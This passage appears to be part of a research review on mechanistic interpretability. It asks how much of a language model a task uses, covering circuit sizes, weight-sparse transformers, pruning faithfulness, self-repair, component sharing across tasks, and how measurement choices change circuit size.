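The part is even smaller when measured in edges. Conmy and colleagues rewrote the hand-found Greater-Than circuit as 262 edges, or 0.8% of the graph, while ACDC kept 68 edges, or 0.2%. The figure of 262 depends on their judgement about which links into the heads' queries to include. They included only those from the early MLP blocks, because otherwise these links would have made up more than half of the circuit. On IOI, one ACDC run kept nine heads, all among the original 26, and these were enough to do the task. However, that run used a single sentence template, and a lower threshold gave 443 edges and several heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed. In larger models, Hanna and colleagues (2025) found averages of 0.7% to 3% of edges, which is in the same range.

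The Greater-Than circuit works on more than one sentence pattern, recovering 88.9% of performance on sentences about price ranges. On a list of rising years it recovered only 67.8%, but adding one MLP block and two heads raised this to 90.3%. The circuit also operates where it produces the wrong answer. When a prompt says that a war "ended" in 1732 and "started" in 17-something, GPT-2 small still predicts a later year, using the same components.

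### Why a task might need so little

A language model has to continue recipes, football reports and computer code, but almost none of the knowledge it stores for these helps it choose between "Mary" and "John". The model doesn't use most of its stored knowledge on any one input. If it stored each piece of knowledge in its own place, most of its parts would be unused on that input too.

The second step is the doubtful one, because a model may store many things in the same neurons. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) starts from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that an ordinary model approximates a much larger network in which each concept has its own unit and few connections. The ordinary model has too few neurons for this, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. A task could then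 use very few concepts and still depend on many neurons.

If this hypothesis is right, a model that cannot spread out its concepts should have smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by training transformers with almost all weights set to zero.

### Training and pruning a weight-sparse transformer

Their models follow the general design of GPT-2, usually with eight layers, and learn to predict Python code. After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix, by absolute value, and sets the rest to zero. The model starts out dense, with almost all its weights nonzero, and the share of weights kept shrinks over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels (single coordinates) of the residual stream, which makes it harder to spread a concept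 across many channels. One of the team explains in a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, that the zero weights are there to ensure that the connections really are few.

The team then wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

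To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues attach an on-off switch to every node. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one point where a block reads from or writes to a channel of the residual stream. Gradient descent sets the switches to minimize a combination of the error on the task and the number of nodes left on. The target loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. They report circuit size as the number of edges among the remaining nodes, where an edge is a single nonzero weight. An edge in the IOI circuit links two whole components, so its 1,041 edges are not comparable with these counts.

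They replace each switched-off node with its average over the whole training distribution. This is stricter than the ablation in the IOI study, which averaged over sentences with the same template and so kept the grammar. Gao and colleagues point out that in the set-or-string task, the two versions of a prompt use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them would never reveal the nodes that copy the name. Averaging over all kinds of code removes the name, so the circuit has to include those nodes.

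### How much smaller the circuits are

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicts code about equally well. On average across tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's at any given task loss. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged the sparse model's performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

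The quotation-mark circuit is small enough to draw in full, with 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP block detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive output for double quotes and a negative output for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and the second to copy its type. The main parts of the circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, including the nine that the task uses.

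Other circuits are less cleanly separated from the rest of the network. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. The team's simplified drawing has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with another 1,217 connections to the network. The team removed some of these by hand as redundant and rescaled what remained. The explanation still led to a correct prediction. Averaging should dilute the signal in a long list, and the full model does fail on long nested lists. Gao and colleagues found that dense models of similar ability fail in the same way.

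The factor of 16 is mixed evidence for the view that a task uses a small part of the model. A model can do these tasks with very few connections if training forces it to, but an ordinary model of the same ability needed 16 times as many, as one would expect if its concepts are in superposition. The factor also compares only the number of connections used, while the fraction of the model used would also depend on how many nonzero weights each model has.

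Setting many weights to zero doesn't seem to be enough to give a model simpler circuits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that removing weights from image-recognition transformers after training did not simplify their circuits. The suggested reason is that a pruned model keeps the organization it learned with all its weights, whereas a model trained with few weights learns to organize its computation around them.

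### What the sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Much of this difference comes from hardware, because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its block-multiplying units and about 60 trillion on its other units.

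At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and better predictions, but the team had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

They therefore also tried using sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's quote-type signal and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quote. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models represent some of the same things, but they don't show that the dense model's circuit is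 small.

### Are the small circuits real?

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with one dense and three sparse two-layer models trained on simple stories. Drori counted nodes instead of edges. On two tasks, matching a pronoun to a name and a simplified form of IOI, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the third, choosing between a question mark and a period, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The comparison is looser than the original because the models differed in their number of nonzero weights.

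Drori's main concern was whether the circuits show what the full model does. In one test, a nonsense task, the model had to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is", and the same sentence about a girl with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task took about 10 nodes, so the result of pruning does depend on what the model has learned. But if switching nodes off can produce a behaviour that makes no sense, a small circuit with a good score is weak evidence that the model contained that circuit before pruning.

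Some circuits also worked differently from the model they came from. One head in the full model found the name by attending to it. In the pruned model, it attended equally to every word and got the right answer only because the remaining nodes were nearly inactive on everything except names. Another node detected questions in the pruned model but not in the original.

The clearest failure was on simplified IOI. Drori pruned only on prompts where the two people had opposite genders, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right answer is "him". A circuit can then succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it was not relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced circuits that used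 only the second rule.

Part of the problem may be normalization. A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the final output. Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.1 toward the right answer in a stream of size 10, which gives 2/10 = 0.2 after rescaling. If pruning keeps only two of these nodes and shrinks the stream to size 1, the result is still 0.2, so the task appears to need only two nodes. When Drori fixed the scaling factors at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. *Sparse but Not Simpler* reports a similar effect in image models, where pruned models' circuits can look smaller than those of dense models unless the scaling is fixed. However, fixing the scaling did not reliably make Drori's circuits more faithful. On the same-gender prompts, it helped in one model and hurt in another.

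The results do not transfer directly to the OpenAI circuits. Drori replaced ablated nodes with zero instead of the mean because this gave smaller circuits. He later wrote that the mean might have been more faithful, though the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes instead of 10. Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits fail the strictest tests of faithfulness, but argued that mean ablation was unlikely to make circuits look too good, since pushing activations to unusual values should usually harm performance. That is plausible for an arbitrary ablation, but pruning searches a huge number of combinations for ones that help, and the nonsense task shows how effective such a search can be.

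A commenter on Drori's post, apparently from the OpenAI team, praised the work, did not dispute the main finding, and called the evidence that nodes change their roles "very crisp". The commenter was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, because "in our experiments we generally found the opposite". Another commenter had seen similar problems with a different method and proposed a harder test, in which an adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit to ablate to do the most damage. Drori considers the pruning method flawed but draws no conclusion about sparse training itself, and leaves open whether sparse models would still have smaller circuits under a more faithful method.

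Some evidence for idle knowledge does not depend on pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set single MLP weights to zero and recorded where in a text the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, for example near verbs of speech like "shouted". A weight passed if, on new text, restoring it only where the rule held undid at least 75% of the damage from zeroing it, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. The rule could cover no more than half of the text.

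About 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from an OpenAI sparse model passed reliably, compared with 10% in a sparse model of Drori's and 1.5% in the dense version of Drori's model. A weight that passes has most of its effect in one describable kind of context and does little elsewhere, as the argument from idle knowledge predicts. The weights that failed may also be idle most of the time, but in a pattern too complicated for a short rule to describe, or their effects may be too small to measure.

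## The view that tasks draw on broad, shared machinery

Published circuits are small partly because researchers search for the smallest set of units that can do a task. Such a set can leave out units that the full model uses, and the units in it may also serve many other tasks. Some researchers therefore think that a task uses more of a model than its circuit includes, and that different tasks use many of the same units.

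### When either of two parts is enough

Suppose a model scores 4 points on a task. Components A and B can each supply the same 3 points, so having both adds nothing. Component C supplies the last point.

| Ablated | Score left | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 3 |
| A and C | 3 | 1 |

A and B each get a score of zero when ablated alone, although together they account for three-quarters of the performance. The smallest faithful circuit consists of C and either A or B. Ablating A and C still leaves 3 of the 4 points, because B takes over. If the model had eight more copies of A, two components would still be enough for the task, though eleven would carry information the model can use for it.

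*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such cases as logic gates. A and B form an OR gate, where either input is enough. In an AND gate every input is necessary, and in an ADDER gate the inputs contribute separately, as C does here. The smallest faithful circuit contains every edge into the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge into each OR gate. Disabling the task requires removing every edge into the OR gates but only one into each AND gate. The smallest circuit that can perform the task may therefore be larger or smaller than the smallest one whose removal disables it.

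Chen and colleagues patched in both directions to find the missing OR edges in GPT-2 small. They compared the resulting circuits with ordinary circuits of the same size, from 100 to 5,000 edges, on IOI, Greater-Than and an agreement task. Both were about equally faithful, but removing the new circuits did more damage. The difference was largest for EAP, which misses both edges of an OR gate. ACDC and Edge Pruning tend to keep one edge, but not always the same one, so one task can have several distinct faithful circuits.

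On IOI, the edges into an OR gate almost always came from components with the same function, as one would expect of backups. It is less clear how common OR gates are, because ACDC found roughly equal numbers of OR, AND and ADDER edges, while mask-based methods found mostly ADDER edges.

### Self-repair

The backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found in the IOI circuit were an early example of self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for an ablated one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that whole layers can do this too. When they ablated one attention layer while a model recalled a fact, another layer compensated. They were surprised to find this even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and so encourages backups.

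Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then studied individual attention heads on a broad sample of text. They found self-repair in many later layers of several models, but it was noisy and incomplete, and its strength varied from head to head. Part of it came from a small set of MLP neurons that normally erase what earlier components have written, and so have less to erase when one of those components is ablated.

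*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this kind of release explains much more of self-repair. Suppose one neuron adds 5 points to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 2, for a total of 3. Ablating the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. The smaller drop can look like the work of a backup, even though no inactive part has switched on.

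Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They gradually turned down the true-or-false signal in these neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later units, mostly neurons and similar small parts. The contributions of 68 units changed roughly in proportion to the change in the signal, 52 of them in the opposite direction. A backup that switches on only when needed should contribute nothing new until the signal gets weak. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the contributions of seven of the ten heads they could test this way also changed in the opposite direction to the signal.

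If they are right, some apparent spares already contribute in the intact model, and a full account of what the task engages should include them. But they chose the 81 units because their output weights favour or suppress words related to truth, so the figure of 68 is weak evidence of how common such units are in general. They also studied only tasks with a one-word answer.

### A model built to have small circuits

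*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) measures both how much of a model is enough to do a task and how much is enough to break it when removed. The model was designed for interpretability research, has five layers, and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but at each position in the text the model sets all but the eight largest activations to zero. Unlike OpenAI's weight-sparse models, which have few connections, this one has few active neurons, with the aim of making each neuron specialize.

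After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. With only 11 MLP neurons left on, it still gives "eat" at least 95% of that probability. Some of these neurons respond to words such as "something", one tracks the character's hunger, and later ones make "eat" more likely. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same search on 16 prompts, including this one, and reached the 95% target on 15 of them, with a median of 12 neurons out of about 41,000.

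They then did the reverse, switching off the circuit and leaving everything else on. These are six of the results:

| Next word | Neurons enough for 95% | Probability left after removing them | Neurons to remove to leave 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| mirror | 3 | 90% | more than 50 |
| treasure | 12 | 61% | 37 |
| chase | 13 | 47% | 39 |
| eat | 11 | 20% | 11 |
| cry | 15 | 1% | 3 |
| table | 19 | 1% | 4 |

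The percentages are shares of the full model's probability for the word. Three neurons are enough to complete "She brushed her hair and looked in the" with "mirror", but removing them barely lowers the probability of that word. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to redundant pathways. For six of the 15 circuits that met the target, removing the neurons left about a third or more of the probability. Removing 11 random neurons left 99.8% of the probability of "eat", so the circuit neurons matter more than most neurons.

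The results for "cry" and "table" show the opposite. Many neurons have to work together to produce the word, and losing three or four of them stops it. A sufficient circuit therefore understates what the model can use on some prompts but not on others. The counts leave out attention heads, and each circuit covers a single prompt, so a circuit for a whole task would probably be larger. Only 40 neurons can be active at any one position, so 12 is also less striking than it looks beside 41,000.

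Backups are not universal in ordinary models either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing 75 circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters reduced accuracy to 0.0% in 69 cases and to 0.44% in the other six. This is strong evidence that the models had no other way to do the task, but weaker evidence that the circuits were specific to it, since removing something that a model needs for every task would have the same effect.

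### The same heads in two tasks

Evidence that tasks share components goes back at least to Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They compared IOI in GPT-2 Medium with a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and names the colour of one. The sentences look different, but both tasks require the model to pick one of several words in the text and copy it. Of the 32 heads that were among the most important 2% for either task, 25 were important for both.

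The tasks differed mainly in how the model chose the word to copy. On IOI, some heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, while on the colour task other heads steer them toward the right object. GPT-2 Medium was right only 49.6% of the time on the colour task, so Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads in the middle layers to make them act more as they do on IOI. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the copying heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit. This is better evidence of a shared procedure than the overlap alone. However, they patched only heads and let the MLP blocks recompute their outputs, so the overlap count leaves out any sharing among MLP blocks.

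### Are circuits specific to their tasks?

Two tasks might share a component because they use the same procedure, or because the model needs that component for almost anything. Li and Subramani tried to distinguish these explanations using six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about colours, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a collection of school science questions. They tested five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters.

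For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the units and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these sets. They did this separately for components and MLP neurons, using both EAP-IG and RelP. They measured reuse as the share of an example's top units that belong to the task's circuit, which is high when the same units recur across examples.

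They tested each circuit by setting it to zero and checking accuracy on 200 new examples. Removing 10% of a model could do harm whichever parts went, so they also removed a random set of units with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. They defined

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

If a model gets everything right when intact, 80% right without the random set, and 24% right without the circuit, necessity is 0.56.

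The last measure, the specificity gap, is the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit minus the average it loses without each of the other five tasks' circuits. If addition loses 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 59 without each of the others, the gap is 1 point, and the circuit is barely specific to addition.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
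|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse across examples | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The component circuits found with EAP-IG were stable across examples and clearly mattered, but about equally to every task. The RelP component circuits are harder to interpret because removing them did little more harm than removing random components. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks than the EAP-IG circuits, but few neurons recurred across examples.

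The results do not seem to depend on zero ablation. With mean ablation, the gap was 1.6 points for EAP-IG components and 36.1 points for neurons. SAE features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons, with an average gap of 28.3% of the original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components.

Results on IOI suggest one reason why so few neurons recur. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the features common to at least half of the IOI examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features made the correct name far less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary by example. A feature-level circuit for IOI in general would therefore leave out the features that lead the model to predict the correct name.

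They also split each pair of component circuits into the components in both and those in only one. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing those in only one circuit generally hurt other tasks at least as much as that circuit's own task. The exception was again addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when the components found only in its circuit were removed, while other tasks lost 25%.

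### Why whole MLP blocks recur

In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of the model's MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads, and at least two had roles that would be useful in many tasks. One sent 76% of its attention to the start-of-text marker, a common pattern called an attention sink. Another attended mostly to the content of the prompt, with about a third of its attention on the digits in the addition task and nearly half on the names in IOI.

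Li and Subramani did not examine what the 14 blocks do, but they suggest that MLP blocks turn words into more useful representations and supply stored knowledge, which would help with almost any task. The tasks may instead use different neurons in the same blocks and only appear to share machinery.

The fixed circuit size accounts for some of the overlap. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so a circuit made of the top 10% has about 24. MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits in the two Gemma models, and Gemma 2 2B has only 26 of these blocks. Two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, however different the tasks are. The Llama and Qwen circuits could have differed more between tasks but still showed almost no specificity with EAP-IG, so circuit size cannot be the whole explanation.

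### Separate neurons for separate kinds of reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a single pool of shared machinery. The study examined whether language models, like the human brain, use different networks for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. It tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from these four domains.

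Each task consisted of prompt pairs with a small difference that changes the answer, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". Han and colleagues scored every MLP neuron by attribution patching and kept the top 0.1% for each task, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. These sets of neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% (intersection over union) for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains.

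They then ablated the neurons selected for one task while the model did another, replacing the neurons' activations with those from the other version of the prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. They never tested a task with its own neurons ablated, so its dependence on those neurons did not inflate these figures.

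The average of 25.9 leans heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and so supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. The individual domains varied a good deal:

| Domain whose neurons were ablated | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

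Giving the four domains equal weight would lower the within-domain average to about 19 points. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. Some tasks within a domain are also close variants, such as the same kind of sum in digits and in words. But the contrast appeared in all six models, and the overlap between neurons still carried information after Han and colleagues controlled for similarity of meaning. In GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other. This suggests shared vocabulary is not enough to produce the full pattern.

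### How both findings can hold

Most of the disagreement disappears when circuits are measured in the same units. Suppose an MLP block has 1,000 neurons, and addition depends on ten of them while a question about floating objects depends on ten others. Ablating the whole block ruins both tasks, so they share a component, but ablating only the ten neurons for addition leaves the other task intact. Li and Subramani found both patterns in the same models, with almost no specificity for components and a gap of nearly 30 points for neurons. Their neuron results agree with those of Han and colleagues.

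The results also depend on how many neurons are selected. Han and colleagues repeated their ablations in Qwen2.5-32B with more neurons per task. Removing the top 0.1% of neurons for one domain lowered scores by 18.3 points in that domain and 2.0 points in others. At 5%, the losses rose to 43.0 and 16.6 points. Across the six models, the overlap between domains also grew, from 3.0% to 10.2%. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but two random sets containing 5% of the neurons would overlap by only about 2.6%. Li and Subramani likewise found that the gap for neurons shrank, from 29.4 to 18.1 points with EAP-IG, when they kept 30% of each example's neurons instead of 10%.

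The neurons with the strongest effect on a task tend to be specific to it or its domain, while lower-ranked neurons tend to be more general. Even the long ranking may understate how much tasks share, because it leaves out neurons that respond the same way to both versions of a prompt.

Neither study can show how much of a model a task needs, because both fixed the number of units in advance. Li and Subramani's task circuits vary in size, but only because the examples of some tasks have more units in common. Both teams tested what happens without the selected units, but not whether the model could do the task with those units alone.

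## The view that circuit size depends on how it is measured

Researchers have to let a circuit's size vary to find out how much of a model a task needs. The size they find depends on how faithful the circuit must be, what replaces the ablated activations and how the search works. On this view, IOI has no single circuit size in GPT-2 small, because each combination of these choices gives a different one.

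### The faithfulness target

Elimadi tested whether a model with simpler internal representations also has smaller circuits, by training copies of GPT-2 small further on a billion tokens of web text. One copy, the standard model, continued with ordinary next-token prediction. Another, the robust model, received adversarial training, in which an attack looks for small changes to the token vectors that worsen the model's predictions, and the model learns to predict well despite them. After training, the same attack raised the robust model's loss by 0.36 and the standard model's by 1.64. Both models still chose the right name on more than 99% of IOI prompts.

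Elimadi ranked all 32,491 edges in each model with EAP-IG and recorded the first size on a fixed list that reached each target.

| Faithfulness target | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 edges (1.6%) | 1,000 edges (3%) |
| 80% | 1,000 (3%) | 1,000 (3%) |
| 85% | 1,000 (3%) | 1,000 (3%) |
| 90% | 4,000 (12%) | 1,000 (3%) |
| 95% | 16,000 (49%) | 2,000 (6%) |

Which model has the smaller circuit depends on the target. The standard model's circuit is smaller at 70%, and the two are the same size at 80% and 85%. The robust model's circuit is a quarter the size of the standard model's at 90% and an eighth the size at 95%.

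The ranking changes because the two size-faithfulness curves cross:

| Edges kept | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Robust model | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The standard model's curve rises faster at first, then goes nearly flat, with 7,000 extra edges adding only four points. Where a curve is this flat, a small change in the target greatly changes the circuit size. The standard model's circuit would have 2,000 edges at a target of 88% and 16,000 at 92%.

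The robust model's curve dips from 0.97 at 2,000 edges to 0.92 at 4,000. Elimadi uses the smallest circuit that reaches 95%, which has 2,000 edges. If every larger circuit on the list also had to reach 95%, the robust model's size would be 8,000 edges, and its advantage would shrink from eightfold to twofold.

The list of sizes is also coarse, with each size from 1,000 upwards about double the one before. A result of 16,000 means that 8,000 edges were too few and 16,000 were enough, so the curve may have crossed the target anywhere between 25% and 49% of the graph. The robust model's 2,000 could likewise be anything from 1,001 to 2,000, so the true ratio at 95% lies between about 4 and 16. The tie at 85% means only that both curves crossed the target somewhere between 512 and 1,000 edges, and one circuit could still be nearly twice the size of the other. These ranges assume that no curve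 rose above the target and fell back below it between two listed sizes.

When the whole curve is summarized as one area, which model does better depends on the scale used for k. Elimadi measured the area with k on a logarithmic scale and got 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the robust one, so the standard model did better. But half of that scale covers circuits of fewer than 180 edges, which fall far short of doing the task in either model. With k on a linear scale, as in MIB's CPR, the same values give areas of about 0.94 for the standard model and 0.96 for the robust one.

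Comparisons between tasks are just as sensitive to the target. In the standard model, Greater-Than reaches 85% with 128 edges, 90% with 256 and 95% with 8,000. The IOI circuit is therefore about 8 times as large as the Greater-Than circuit at 85%, 16 times as large at 90% and twice as large at 95%.

The robust model's advantage at high targets seems to extend beyond the first pair of models. Elimadi trained six robust models with different attack strengths, and all six needed at most 2,000 edges at both 90% and 95%. In a second pair, trained on a different collection of web text, the robust model needed 1,000 edges at 90% and 2,000 at 95%, while the standard model needed 4,000 and 8,000. The order at 70% did not carry over to this pair, where the robust model had the smaller circuit at that target too. Elimadi trained each model only once, so the results do not show how much circuit size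 varies between training runs.

### The same two models counted in features

Elimadi also counted SAE features. Each model had its own SAE with 12,288 features, trained on the residual stream two-thirds of the way through the model. One count includes every feature active at the words that matter for the task, such as the names in an IOI sentence. The others include only the features that make up 50% or 90% of the total attribution score.

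| Task | Model | Active features | Features for 50% | Features for 90% | Share of active features for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Standard | 1,612 | 48 | 343 | 21.3% |
| IOI | Robust | 1,196 | 43 | 276 | 23.1% |
| Greater-Than | Standard | 563 | 14 | 90 | 16.0% |
| Greater-Than | Robust | 360 | 8 | 63 | 17.5% |

The robust model uses fewer features at every level. Elimadi trained two more SAEs per model from different random starting points, and the robust model again had fewer active features and lower 90% counts. However, the robust model uses a slightly larger share of its active features. Elimadi prefers the absolute number because that is how many features someone studying the model would have to inspect.

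These counts would suggest that the robust model has the simpler mechanism for IOI at every level of faithfulness, but the edge counts support that only at 90% and above. The Greater-Than counts are weaker evidence because the robust model is also worse at that task. It gives valid years 0.44 more probability than invalid ones, compared with 0.67 for the standard model, and may use fewer features because it does less of the task.

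### Ablation, token positions and the score

A target such as 85% also depends on how the researcher measures faithfulness. Miller and colleagues compared the procedures of seven circuit studies published between 2020 and 2023 and found that no two were the same. They then retested the IOI circuit, which had scored 87% in the original study by Wang and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of heads with particular connections between them, but they tested it by ablating the heads outside it. This left every connection between the remaining heads intact, including those that were not part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, and kept to the token positions that Wang and colleagues had specified, the median score was well over 100%. Ignoring the token positions lowered the score, as did replacing average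 activations with activations from single corrupted sentences. Averaging over more sentences raised it.

The score also depends on whether researchers average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the same circuit when they divided first. The middle half of the scores for individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average even if its logit difference is much too large on some prompts and too small on others.

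The corrupted sentences set the zero point of the faithfulness scale. Suppose the full model scores 4 and a circuit scores 2.8. If the corrupted sentences contain three unrelated names, the fully corrupted model scores about 0, and the circuit's faithfulness is 2.8 / 4, or 70%. If they contain the same two names swapped, the fully corrupted model assigns a higher probability to the wrong name and scores about −4. Faithfulness is then (2.8 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 85%. Wang and colleagues used unrelated names and Elimadi used swapped ones, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

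All of this also affects circuit size. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran ACDC on IOI in GPT-2 small with the same threshold and two kinds of ablation. With counterfactual ablation, the circuits had 353 edges on average and chose the right name 91% of the time. With zero ablation, they had 2,195 edges and were right 88% of the time. The training objective matters too. Edge Pruning kept 499 edges when trained to match the model's full output distribution and 320 when trained only to get the answer right.

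The choice of ablation does not always change circuit size. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, pruned four small image-recognition networks with zero and mean ablation. The two methods produced circuits of nearly the same size, for example 20 and 19 neurons in a network that reads handwritten digits. But many of these circuits matched the network only when the ablated units were set to particular values. Hadad and colleagues checked whether each circuit would still match the network for every set of values that slightly altered images could produce in those units. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits passed, depending on the network and the ablation.

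### Many circuits for one task

Suppose a researcher fixes the target, the ablation and the score. One might then expect a good search to return the same circuit every time. Chen and colleagues (2026) show that it can return very different ones. They use a learned mask with zero ablation, so the remaining edges have to do the task alone. After finding one circuit, they search again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

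L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

The first three terms reward circuits that get the answer right, have few edges and leave the rest of the model unable to do the task. The λ values set how much each of the other terms counts relative to the first. The overlap term is

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e in the earlier circuit

Here |E| is the number of edges in the graph, and σ(l_e) is a number between 0 and 1 that increases as the search becomes more likely to keep edge e.

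On IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, an intersection over union of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges. Without the penalty, two runs from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%.

The two circuits differ much less in their components than in their edges. Each contains a small share of the model's edges, and few of those edges are in both circuits. But each contains roughly 70% of the model's heads and MLP blocks, and the two sets of components overlap by 64%.

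The set of edges shared by every circuit shrank as the team found more circuits. Twenty runs with the penalty produced circuits that averaged 929 edges and were right more than 99% of the time. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, while 7,382 edges, or 23% of the graph, appeared in at least one. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, 20 circuits shared 39 edges, but those circuits were right only about 80% of the time.

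The results don't fit the idea that the first two circuits are backups for each other. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, but the model then gets only 46% of the answers right, about what guessing would give. Either the second circuit needs the 96 edges it shares with the first, or the thousands of other edges still running interfere with it. Either way, a circuit that works alone may not work independently inside the full model.

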